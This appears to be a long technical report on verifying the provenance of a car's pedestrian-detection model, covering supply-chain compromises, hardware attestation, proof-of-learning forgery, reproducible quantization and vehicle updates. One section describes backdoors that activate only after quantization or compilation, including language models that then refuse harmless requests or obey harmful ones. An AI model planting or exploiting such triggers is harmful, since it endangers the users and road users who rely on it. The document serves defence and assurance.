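1. An outsider proposed a change to TanStack's code, and an automatic job ran the outsider's code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code put altered files in a cache, where later jobs look for packages they have downloaded before.
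3. When the release job next ran, it loaded the cache and so ran the attacker's code, which took the job's login token from memory and published the packages with it.

Unit 42 found that the cache named its entries using a hash of the public list of required packages, not of the stored files. The attacker could therefore compute the right name in advance, and a matching name was no evidence about the contents. A cache of decoded training images would have the same weakness if the cluster named each entry after the original image's digest and never checked the decoded copy.

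Many reports, including Unit 42's, said these packages met Build Level 3, SLSA's highest. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) quotes Ashish Kurmi of the security company StepSecurity, who called this the first documented npm worm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations, with provenance at Build Level 3. The SLSA project accepts that the attestations were valid but says npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that a Level 3 platform would have blocked the poisoned cache.

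The standard supports the SLSA project's position on this point, though the project has an interest in defending it. Level 3 requires a platform to stop one run from influencing another, even within the same project, and the attack depended on that influence. A provenance record has no level of its own. It identifies a builder, and the reader has to find out which level that builder meets. TanStack's records identified GitHub's ordinary hosted machines as the builder. Projects on GitHub can reach Level 3 by building through a shared workflow instead of their own, but they then depend on whoever controls that workflow.

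StepSecurity was right about the practical danger when it warned that "a compromised build step can produce a validly-attested but malicious package", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Level 3 would have prevented this attack, but the SLSA project concedes that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still obtain valid provenance. For instance, two reviewers might approve a change to the detector's training code without noticing that it alters certain images, and a Level 3 cluster would then accurately record the result.

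The TanStack packages came from the expected repository, workflow and branch, so stricter provenance checks wouldn't have exposed them. The useful clue was that new packages appeared on npm even though both release runs failed because the project's tests did. Standard SLSA tools don't check whether a run succeeded, but the SLSA project thinks an alert could have caught the attack within minutes. An in-toto layout could require a signed link from a successful test. The tests would have to run on a separate system with its own identity, because otherwise the attacker could sign that link with the stolen token too.

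### When the record gives the attacker away

Three weeks later, attackers published malicious versions of 32 packages that Red Hat maintains for its web console. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the attack to a GitHub account that the attackers had taken over through a malicious code-editor extension. Red Hat found no product that contained the affected versions. *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"*, by the security company SafeDep, counts 96 malicious versions, all with valid provenance. The attackers had created temporary branches in Red Hat's repositories and rewritten the release workflow there. Before accepting a package, npm checked the repository and the workflow's file name but not the branch.

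Isolating builds from each other would not have stopped this attack, because the attackers wrote the build instructions. But this time the provenance revealed the attack. SafeDep compared a malicious version with the genuine one before it and found that the genuine version came from the main branch and the malicious one from a throwaway branch. A user who accepted only packages from the main branch would have rejected the malicious version. The "ref" field in the detector's record names the branch, so the carmaker's release software should refuse any checkpoint whose "ref" is not the main branch. That rule is only as strong as the controls on the main branch, such as the Source Track's requirement for two reviewers.

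Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026), published on 28 August, reports a later attack in which ten malicious versions of another npm package again all had valid provenance.

Provenance helped investigators in December 2024, after an attack on Ultralytics, which makes popular Python software for training object detectors. Attackers first corrupted the project's automated build, so versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 reached PyPI through the normal workflow with valid attestations. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 followed a few days later without attestations, because they had bypassed the workflow and been uploaded with a token that still worked. The missing attestations helped PyPI's analysts separate the two intrusions because the project's normal releases had them. If a carmaker records provenance for only some of its training runs, an investigator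 will learn very little from a missing record.

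## Checking a training claim without trusting the trainer

The detector's checkpoint has a provenance record, signed by the training cluster, that lists "pedestrians v7" as the training dataset. If the cluster's administrators had used different images, they could have signed the same record, and every check described so far would still pass. Spoczynski and Melara count this among the gaps in current tools, which have no efficient way to bind signed statements about training data to the resulting model.

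An outsider who doesn't trust the cluster can ask for evidence from the processor that ran the training, repeat some of the work, or demand a mathematical proof. The carmaker has to prepare for any of these when it trains the model, because an investigator in 2041 can't reconstruct the evidence from the checkpoint alone.

### A signature from the processor

A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest, including the operating system and its administrators. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and can sign a hardware attestation of what it has loaded there. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, used Intel's SGX environment to train models this way. For the detector, the procedure would be:

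1. The processor hashes the training program as it loads. This hash is called a *measurement*.
2. The program hashes the dataset, the network's architecture and the training settings as it reads them.
3. It trains the network and hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the other hashes, using a key that the manufacturer has certified.

The investigator checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificate. She must also check that the measurement matches that of a program someone she trusts has read, because the carmaker could load a program that hashes one dataset and trains on another.

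Hashing and signing add little time to training. The largest network that Duddu and colleagues trained, an image classifier with 14.7 million weights, took almost 11 hours, and hashing and signing added 1.39 seconds. But they compared this with training that already runs inside SGX, so the figure excludes the overhead of the protected environment itself. They also used no graphics processor.

In PAL*M, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) combined Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, with an NVIDIA H100 GPU to train GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights. When the dataset fitted into protected memory, the program hashed it once, which lengthened a run of nearly seven hours by 0.014%.

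A 20 TB dataset has to stay on disk, where an administrator could swap an image after the program has hashed it. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record every time the program reads it and combine the results in a multiset hash. They multiply 2,048-bit numbers instead of adding short ones, so the attack on Gan and Ghodsi's sums does not apply. They also hash each record together with its position, so the total changes if the disk returns image 7 instead of image 3. The scheme raised the overhead to 5.61%, again compared with a machine that already used TDX.

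They spent about 2.4 milliseconds on each record. Hashing a 500 KB image would take roughly another 2 milliseconds, so one pass through the detector's 40 million images would take about 49 hours of processor time. A cluster can spread that over many processors.

### Training on many graphics processors

The invented training run used 64 GPUs, which have to exchange results after every batch. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the direct links between H100s are unprotected, so protected traffic has to go through the host computer instead. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured the effect on four GPUs. Each training step took 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to 3.03 times.

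NVIDIA's newer Blackwell processors encrypt the direct links between them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, report that protection added 10 to 13% overhead to training on eight of these processors. They work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the result, and they measured speed but did not test whether the protection holds. They also used only one machine, whereas the detector's run would need eight.

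The hardware attestation is also incomplete on machines with several Blackwell B300 processors, where the host runs the software that connects them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that a customer cannot yet include that software, or the routes it sets up, in the evidence. Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training across several machines to future work.

### Testing a model without revealing it

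Testing needs much less computing than training, so it suits a protected environment better. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a model owner and an auditor who don't trust each other. In the detector's case, the environment creates an encryption key, and the processor signs a statement that the key belongs to a known testing program. The carmaker encrypts the model to that key, and the test laboratory does the same with its images and scoring code. The environment runs the test and releases only the score. The processor signs the score together with the digests of the model, the code and the images.

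The laboratory's 99.2% result would no longer depend on the honesty of whoever ran the test. The carmaker could not tune the detector to the test images, because it would never see them. The result would still depend on the quality of those images.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove that the model in use at the time of an accident had passed its audit. The car's computer would also have to produce evidence of which model it had loaded.

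Their prototype ran a small version of the language model Llama 3.1 on an ordinary processor, because the protected environment they chose, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, did not support GPUs. Running it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (pieces of words), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on an unprotected GPU. Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor that is also unprotected. In the later H100 system of Chantasantitam and colleagues, measuring and signing added much less overhead, at most 11.24% on a standard language-model test, in addition to the overhead of the protected environment itself.

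### What happens when someone extracts the key

All of this evidence depends on the processor's signing key staying secret, and researchers have repeatedly extracted such keys. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker fits a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the fact that the encryption always produces the same value for the same data at the same address. According to SC Media, attackers could also use keys obtained through TEE.fail to breach NVIDIA's GPU protection, and neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue mitigations.

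*TEE Anchor* notes that machines in closely guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to install the device by hand. This helps little if the carmaker trains in its own data centre, since the party under suspicion then controls physical access. Training on machines rented from a cloud provider would be better evidence, but it would not remove the risk, because attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the root secret behind the hardware attestation keys of one generation of AMD server processors using software alone.

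Anyone with a signing key extracted from a processor can sign a hardware attestation for a training run that never happened. The *Weight Custody Manifest*, an open standard that the company OPAQUE released in 2026, shows how hard this is to detect. It lets a model's builder keep the weights encrypted on a customer's computers until the hardware meets agreed conditions. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the customer's protected program first requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor signs the challenge together with a measurement of the program and a new encryption key. The broker checks the certificates, the signature, any revocations and the age of the evidence, then sends the decryption key in a form that only that program can read.

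A thief with an extracted key can answer all of those challenges correctly. The broker receives a valid signature from a key that the manufacturer certified, and cannot tell from the signature that the key has been copied. The manufacturer can revoke the key, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

The 91 tests that come with the standard don't address this. They check the logic of the reference software against made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on real NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

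Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that a verifier can choose which manufacturer to trust. If the verifier requires results from all of them, a forger has to steal a key from each. Running the audit on more hardware weakens confidentiality, because a single broken environment is enough to leak the model or the test images.

### Repeating part of the training

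A verifier can check a training claim without a special processor by repeating parts of the training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) describes the best-known scheme, designed mainly to let a model's owner show that they did the work of training it. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and records which data was used between them. The verifier picks some of these segments, repeats the training steps from each segment's starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint.

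The results rarely match exactly, because rounding differs from run to run and later steps compound the differences. Jia and colleagues therefore accept a segment if the two sets of weights are close enough.

That tolerance lets a cheat invent a series of checkpoints leading to the weights he wants, then search for data that moves the network from each one to somewhere near the next. Fang and colleagues, including several of the scheme's inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that such forgeries can take far less computation than honest training and can pass verification even when the verifier's settings change. They concluded that building a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

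*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to check the data directly, based on the fact that a network briefly does better on examples it has just seen. A checkpoint should therefore make unusually small errors on the batch that came right before it. The verifier only has to run the network on that batch, which takes less compute than repeating the training. The trainer must commit to the random seed in advance so that they can't choose a convenient data order afterwards. The tests caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but the method is better at confirming that declared images were used than at finding undeclared ones. It could easily miss a few hundred planted images among 40 million.

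### Making two runs match exactly

If repeating the training honestly gave exactly the same bits, the verifier could compare digests instead of allowing a tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh achieved this across three types of NVIDIA GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer and verifier both calculate with more digits than they need and then round, which usually removes the tiny differences between machines. For example, 2.3000001 and 2.2999999 both round to 2.

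Rounding can give the trainer and the auditor different results near a halfway point, where 2.5000001 becomes 3 and 2.4999999 becomes 2. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded in such cases, and the auditor follows the log. Each side puts its checkpoints in its own Merkle tree. If the roots differ, they can find the first step where their results diverge, and a referee only has to repeat that step. The scheme is called optimistic because everyone accepts the trainer's claim unless an auditor objects.

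Srivastava and colleagues replicated the training of ResNet-50, an image network with 23 million weights, and GPT-2. The more precise arithmetic requires extra computation from both the trainer and the auditor, and the trainer also has to store the rounding log.

A verifier with the same type of GPU and the same software can do without the log by forcing every calculation into a fixed order, but this slows training. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang et al., 2022) reports extra training time of up to 746% on one GPU design and up to 196% on another, depending on the network. At 746%, the detector's six-day run would take about seven weeks. Those GPUs are several generations old, so the carmaker should time a few hundred steps on its own cluster before relying on either figure.

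### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a verifier check that a calculation gave a certain result without seeing its private inputs or repeating the calculation. To prove how it trained a model, the carmaker first publishes commitments to the dataset and the weights. A commitment is a short value that fixes the data, as a digest does, but reveals nothing about it. The carmaker then proves that running a stated training algorithm on the committed data produces the committed weights. The verifier doesn't have to see the images or trust a chip manufacturer.

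The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that lets auditors ask for other facts about the same data or model once the trainer has proved that the commitments belong together. A regulator might ask what share of the detector's training images show pedestrians at night, and receive the figure with a proof that it is correct.

The obstacle is computing time, because the prover has to turn every multiplication in every training step into part of the proof. Even for logistic regression, a very simple model, one pass over 262,144 records took 72 seconds, according to Duddu and colleagues. Kaizen, which Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, handles the image network VGG-11, which has about 10 million weights. It takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step on a batch of 16 images. At that rate, one pass through the detector's data, which takes 2.5 million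 steps, would require 71 years of computing, and the detector has five times as many weights as VGG-11.

Training steps are much faster to prove for simpler networks. Sun and Zhang's *zkDL* (2023) reports proving a step in less than a second for an eight-layer network, also with 10 million weights, using batches of 64. This speed doesn't carry over to the detector, which applies each weight at thousands of positions in every image and so has far more multiplications to prove. The largest network with published proving times for full training steps appears to have around 10 million weights.

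*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves only how a finished model scores, although its subtitle refers to proof of training for large language models. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the trainer can't adapt the model to the test. The trainer then proves the score.

A proof takes far less computation if it leaves out the training. Liang and colleagues report times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times come from benchmarks of the main operations. But a model trained on stolen or undeclared data could pass just as easily.

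### What the carmaker could use today

The carmaker could let an independent assessor check the training run by repeating parts of it. The carmaker would fix the order of every calculation, save a checkpoint about every nine minutes, and publish the Merkle root of the resulting 1,000 checkpoints. Each checkpoint has to include the training algorithm's internal state as well as the weights. At perhaps 600 MB each, the checkpoints would take up 600 GB, which is small compared with the 20 TB of images. The assessor would then randomly pick ten of the segments between checkpoints and repeat them on rented GPUs of the same type, which would take about an hour and a half.

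Checking ten of the 1,000 segments is enough to expose a run that used the wrong dataset throughout. But if the trainer put bad images into only ten segments, the assessor would have about a 10% chance of picking one of them.

For a model this small, the assessor can repeat the full training run. It takes 64 GPUs for six days, or 9,216 GPU-hours, which would cost about $28,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. Even if the fixed order doubled the time, repeating the run would cost far less than recalling a fleet. The assessor needs access to the images and the weights, and should do the work before release, while the same hardware is available and before anyone has asked the carmaker to delete an image.

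Hardware attestation can already cover the conversion to 8 bits and the final test, because each fits on a single protected machine, but it would still leave gaps in the 64-GPU training run. Zero-knowledge proofs of training are not feasible for this detector. If the contractor's mislabelled images were already in "pedestrians v7", the assessor's rerun of the training would reproduce the same flawed detector, bit for bit.

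## When a converted model counts as the same model

If the test laboratory got its 99.2% score from the 200 MB checkpoint, the carmaker needs a reason to believe that the score also applies to the 50 MB file in the car. It could try to show any of these:

- Identical bytes: a second team that converts the same checkpoint gets exactly the file in the car.
- Numerical agreement: given the same image, the checkpoint and the converted model produce outputs that differ by no more than a stated amount.
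- Preserved behaviour: the converted model still does what the safety case relies on, such as finding pedestrians at night.

Identical bytes don't guarantee preserved behaviour, because a converter can ruin the detector in exactly the same way every time.

### How a weight becomes eight bits

*Quantization* means storing numbers with fewer bits. An 8-bit whole number runs from −128 to 127, so the converter needs a *scale*, the size of one step. Suppose the largest weight in a layer is 0.635. The converter sets the scale to 0.635 / 127 = 0.005, and a weight of 0.2718 becomes

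0.2718 / 0.005 = 54.36, which rounds to 54.

The car's computer treats 54 as 54 × 0.005 = 0.27, which differs from the original weight by 0.0018. No weight in this layer changes by more than half a step, or 0.0025, but 50 million such errors can add up. A weight of 0.2725 falls exactly halfway between two steps, at 54.5, so two converters may round it differently.

The values that pass between layers also need scales, and their range depends on the image. The converter therefore runs sample images through the network and records the ranges, a step called *calibration*. If all the samples show daylight, the recorded ranges may not suit images of headlights at night. A *compiler* then translates the network into instructions for the car's processor. It may merge operations or reorder additions, which changes the rounding again.

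### Trying to get identical bytes

The best evidence on repeating conversions comes from language models. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) studied GGUF, a file format for running quantized language models on ordinary computers. A developer releases the full-precision weights, and usually somebody else quantizes them, often with the program llama.cpp, and publishes the result.

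Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, two of which contained no weights. For the other 198, they checked whether an outsider could find everything needed to reproduce the file bit for bit: the source weights, any calibration data, and the quantizer's version and build environment, such as the compiler and processor type. In all 198 cases, at least one of these could not be found.

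That zero is largely due to the GGUF format, which has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its metadata alone. The researchers also searched the model cards, the pages that describe each model. Nineteen cards named the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler or the processor type. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148 repositories, or for 111 counting only those that included a full-precision file themselves.

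The researchers then tried to rebuild some files anyway. They chose four repositories of Qwen models from a publisher who discloses more than most, and took a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they could reproduce one of the eight. Two pieces of information were missing:

- The recipe. The name of a 4-bit format suggests one standard recipe, but in three of the models the publisher had kept some groups of weights at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8.
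- A compiler setting called floating-point contraction. It lets the processor multiply and add in one operation and round once instead of twice. In three-digit arithmetic, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 0.01 if the processor first rounds the product to 5.61, and 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end. The quantizer searches for the best scale for each small block of weights, and a difference like this can lead it to another scale.

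With both supplied, seven of the eight files matched on x86, the processor family in most PCs, and five matched on arm64, the family in phones and recent Macs. On x86 the default build already had the right setting for the newer models, so those files needed only the recipe to match. Two of the arm64 failures were harmless differences in how the processors encode blocks of zeros. The file that failed on both came from an older release, which adapts its code to the machine that compiles it, and none of six builds reproduced the file. Two files of an IBM model from the same publisher also matched on x86. These results show that exact re-conversion is possible, but they come from one unusually open publisher.

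In a separate test on one model, turning contraction off made all four formats tested identical across the two processor families. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the measurement error. A proposal to turn contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

Calibration was harder to repeat. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's calibration statistics from the same text with the same release, none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The entries typically differed by about 0.005%, but using the new statistics changed 141 of the 335 groups of weights in the converted file. A carmaker should therefore archive the calibration ranges as well as the images used to produce them.

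The carmaker runs the converter itself, so its second team can use exactly the same program on the same type of machine. When Liu and Tsai repeated a conversion ten times with one program on one machine, they always got the same digest.

### Why signing the converted file isn't enough

A signature on the 50 MB file, in the OMS format or any other, doesn't link the file to the checkpoint. A dishonest converter can change some weights and still produce a valid signature, and often a different organisation signed the checkpoint.

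Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model should sign a list of the inputs: the source weights, recipe, calibration data, build environment and accompanying files. Anyone can then repeat the conversion, compare digests and record the result in a public log.

Some verification schemes require an exact match because any tolerance gives an attacker room to alter the weights. When a verifier had to allow for several honest build environments, about two million small changes, scattered at random among 1.1 billion weights, could pass as normal variation. Targeted changes were a greater threat. Researchers changed the model's next word in two of three trials by editing only the weights for one word and keeping each edit small enough to look normal.

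An exact match proves that somebody converted the checkpoint honestly, but if the checkpoint itself is malicious, the second team will reproduce the malicious result.

### Models that become harmful when converted

A backdoor can also stay inactive until somebody quantizes the model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes these *quantization-conditioned backdoors*, which exploit the small shifts that rounding causes. The released checkpoint behaves well in tests, but quantizing it produces a harmful model, even when the converter is honest and every digest and signature is valid.

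Converting a model from 32-bit to 8-bit precision can activate a hidden backdoor. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports on two image classifiers that each scored about 83% on clean images at 32 bits. One had an ordinary backdoor, whose trigger already worked 94.9% of the time at 32 bits. The other became vulnerable only at lower precision. At 8 bits, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time on both.

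Language models can have the same weakness. *ReQOR* (2026) considers models that, once quantized, insert an attacker's text into their answers, refuse harmless requests, or comply with harmful ones they previously refused. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a similar attack through compilation, using models designed to classify images containing a trigger correctly until somebody compiles them. These attacks may not be easy to carry out. In a preliminary run on a small language model, Liu and Tsai failed to get a working backdoor from published attack code.

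*Quantization Blindspots* (2025) points out that researchers nearly always evaluate backdoor defences on full-precision models, although deployed models are often quantized. The carmaker should run its security tests on the 50 MB file too. Comparing the converted detector with the checkpoint on ordinary road images would show whether it misses pedestrians in general, but probably not whether it misses them only when a trigger is in the picture.

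*ReQOR* repairs the quantized model using the well-behaved full-precision model as a reference, and needs no examples of the attack. A repair that alters the converted weights also changes their digest, so a plain re-conversion will no longer match. The carmaker would have to include the repair in the conversion recipe.

### Inferring a model's origin from its weights

If a supplier kept no conversion record, the carmaker can still look for signs that the two models are related. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, an open-source tool from 2026, estimates whether two language models, or other models built on the same transformer design, share an origin. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, the kit first compares the models' architectures. If that is inconclusive, it combines five measurements of the weights into one score. One measurement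 compares the weight values directly, since these are almost uncorrelated in independently trained models. The others use features that tend to survive further training, such as the relative positions of words in the model's internal representation.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models. It got four wrong, all involving drastic changes such as shrinking a 12-layer network to four layers, and recognised every quantized copy.

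That success is also why the kit can't replace a conversion record. A quantized copy would still resemble its parent if someone had changed a few thousand weights. The kit also classifies models with identical architecture specifications as related before it loads any weights, and those specifications are easy to copy. A high score could help a carmaker discover that a supposedly original network derives from one with a known flaw, but it isn't evidence that the network in the car is the one the laboratory tested. The kit wouldn't work on a detector that isn't a transformer.

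### The aviation standard still in draft

Aircraft makers face the same problem, because engineers train models on large computers and run them on small certified ones. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

The publication date of ARP6983 / ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) expected a first public version in the second quarter of 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation from August, gave a target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The public consultation had opened a few days earlier, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard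 as a draft, with publication due by 31 December.

The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and stay fixed afterwards. It will also exclude aviation's two most demanding assurance levels, A and B.

The draft separates the trained model from its implementation on the aircraft. Between the two is a *model description*, which specifies every operation and weight but leaves out anything that matters only for training. The implementation has to preserve the meaning of that description, and engineers disagree about how strictly. Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023), in *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, took this to mean that the aircraft computer should reproduce the trained model's execution exactly. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*,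 accept small differences as long as the implementation still meets the requirements that the trained model met. They define four levels of detail:

| Level | What engineers specify | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL0 | The mathematical functions | Multiply inputs by weights and add |
| SL1 | The number formats | What 127 + 1 gives in 8 bits |
| SL2 | The order of every operation | Which products to add first |
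| SL3 | Instructions, memory use and rounding | Whether to fuse a multiplication with an addition |

An implementation that matches the trained model at SL3 gives bit-identical outputs. To reach this level, an engineer has to control even details such as the contraction setting that affected llama.cpp.

### Agreement within a bound

Valot and colleagues treat the permitted difference as a budget. For the largest error, the calculation is simple:

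largest error of the implementation ≤ largest error of the trained model + largest difference between the two

One example is a model that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its largest error was 0.55 on the model's output scale and the designers allowed 1.0, so the implementation could differ from the trained model by roughly 0.45. Other accuracy measures were stricter. For example, R², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains, was 0.841. The required minimum was 0.83, which left room for a difference of only 0.008.

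They then compared several versions with the original 32-bit model:

| Version | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit, on an embedded processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit whole numbers | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit whole numbers | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit whole numbers | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit whole numbers | 0.03 | No |

They didn't test 8 bits. Different networks tolerate rounding differently, so this doesn't rule out the 8-bit detector, but the carmaker can't assume that a budget based on the checkpoint's results will cover 8-bit errors.

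A detector outputs boxes and confidences, and a test counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. The usual measure is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 40 by 100 pixels, and the checkpoint's box has the same top left corner but measures 36 by 90. The overlap is 3,240 / 4,000 = 0.81. If conversion shrinks the box by two pixels in each dimension, the overlap falls to 2,992 / 4,000 = 0.748. A test that requires 0.75 would now count this pedestrian as missed.

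A small change in confidence can also change what the model detects. With a threshold of 0.5, the converted model misses a pedestrian if conversion lowers the confidence from 0.51 to 0.49. Valot and colleagues account for this by applying the worst permitted difference to the trained model's outputs and scoring them again. The carmaker could lower the checkpoint's confidences for all real pedestrians by 0.05, count how many stay above the threshold, and repeat with other values to find the largest difference it can accept. It would also have to raise the confidences of false detections, because unnecessary braking is dangerous too.

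### Removing ambiguity from the description

Numerical agreement is hard to achieve if a model's description is ambiguous. Gauffriau and colleagues found an example in max pooling, which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small window. Max pooling sometimes needs extra pixels at the border. Of two common training programs, Keras can add them at the right and bottom only, whereas PyTorch adds them equally on opposite sides. A converter that ignores this difference could shift every window by a pixel, and the detector's boxes might then be slightly off even though nobody had tampered with any file.

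Valot and colleagues stored the detector in ONNX because it is the most widely supported format for exchanging models. But they found that its definitions of some operations lack critical details and that it doesn't define what happens when a number overflows. They also had to edit their exported models by hand before the code generators would accept them. Each edit could change the model's meaning, so someone must review it or use a formally qualified conversion tool.

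A working group called SONNX is developing a safety-related version of ONNX. According to DATE's *SONNX*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, the group aims to meet safety requirements without departing from the ONNX standard. A related project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies formal verification to a small set of operations, which means proving mathematically that their code meets its specification. If the detector used only operations like these, the carmaker would have far fewer ambiguities to check by hand.

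### Testing again on the target

In aviation, manufacturers verify requirements on the equipment that will fly unless they can justify relying on results from elsewhere. Valot and colleagues propose agreement within a bound as such a justification. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, expects manufacturers to document any transformation between training and use and to show that it doesn't degrade the model. If the manufacturer later changes the computer or its software, it has to work out which evidence is still valid.

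Comparing two models' outputs doesn't require labeled images, so the carmaker can run the checkpoint and the converted detector on a million ordinary road images and look for large differences. If the images are a random sample of what the car will encounter and no difference exceeds the bound, the carmaker can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million images would produce one that does. This doesn't cover unusual weather that the sample missed, or an attacker who chooses the image.

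The carmaker does need labels to check for preserved behaviour. Suppose the labelled test set contains 10,000 pedestrians. The checkpoint found 9,920 of them, and the converted detector, running on the vehicle's computer, finds 9,910, so the score falls only from 99.2% to 99.1%. But the converted detector may have missed 30 pedestrians that the checkpoint found, and found 20 that the checkpoint missed. If most of the 30 are children at dusk, the conversion has created a hazard that does not show up in the average. Engineers should therefore look at every newly missed pedestrian as well as the total.

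### A conversion record for the detector

The carmaker can put all this in one record. The values here are invented, and the source and output digests match those in the detector's earlier provenance and signature records.

| Entry | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Source | detector.ckpt, SHA-256 b81e...44c9 |
| Recipe | 8-bit weights, one scale per layer, halves round to the even number; settings file 6c1f...a802 |
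| Calibration | 1,000 images, Merkle root 27d9...f3b5; resulting ranges 90ea...1d4c |
| Tool and build | Converter release 4.2, program digest e35b...7706; compiler version, processor type, contraction off |
| Output | detector-int8.onnx, SHA-256 9f2c...71e0 |
| Repeat conversion | A second team on a separate machine got the same digest |
| Numerical comparison | 1,000,000 unlabelled images; largest difference in confidence 0.04, limit 0.05 |
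| Behaviour on the vehicle computer | 9,910 of 10,000 pedestrians found; 30 newly missed, 20 newly found; engineers' review attached |

The conversion server signs the entries from source to output, the second team signs the repeat conversion, and the test laboratory signs the two comparisons. If the vehicle's software recompiles the 50 MB file into its own format, that step needs another record, and the laboratory should test the compiled result.

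After each new release of the converter, the carmaker repeats the conversion. If the output digest is still 9f2c...71e0, the old test results apply as long as the vehicle's computer and software are the same. If the digest is different, the laboratory has to run both comparisons again, even if the recipe hasn't changed.

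## From signed file to running model in a vehicle

The test laboratory tested a 50 MB file whose digest begins with 9f2c. The results apply to a car on the road only if the same file reaches the car's computer, loads correctly at every start, and stays unchanged in memory while the car drives. Each of these conditions needs its own check.

| Moment | Check | What can still go wrong afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
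| Download | The car verifies the update before installing it | Someone with workshop access replaces the stored file |
| Load | The computer verifies the file while reading it into memory | A bit flips in memory |
| Use | Error-correcting memory and repeated checks catch changed weights | The network uses a wrong weight before the next check |

### Delivering the update with Uptane

Uptane is an open standard for sending software updates to vehicles. *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017), a conference talk, explains that carmakers previously had to choose between tailoring updates to each vehicle on demand and limiting the damage from a break-in. To tailor updates, a server needs a signing key that is always online, where an intruder could use it. Uptane splits the work between two repositories:

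- The *image repository* lists every update available for every electronic control unit (ECU), as the computers in a car are called. Staff sign this list with keys they keep offline.
- The *director repository* tells each vehicle which of those updates to install. It signs these instructions automatically, with online keys.

An ECU that checks both repositories installs a file only if both list the same digest for it. An intruder who takes over the director repository can choose among the carmaker's genuine files but can't add his own.

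Each repository also divides its signing among four roles with separate keys. Uptane defines them roughly as follows:

| Role | What it signs | Attack it helps to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | The other roles' public keys | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The digest and size of each file | Replacing a file |
| Snapshot | Which files the repository released together | *Mix-and-match*: combining files from different releases |
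| Timestamp | Whether there is anything new | *Freeze*: hiding new updates from the car |

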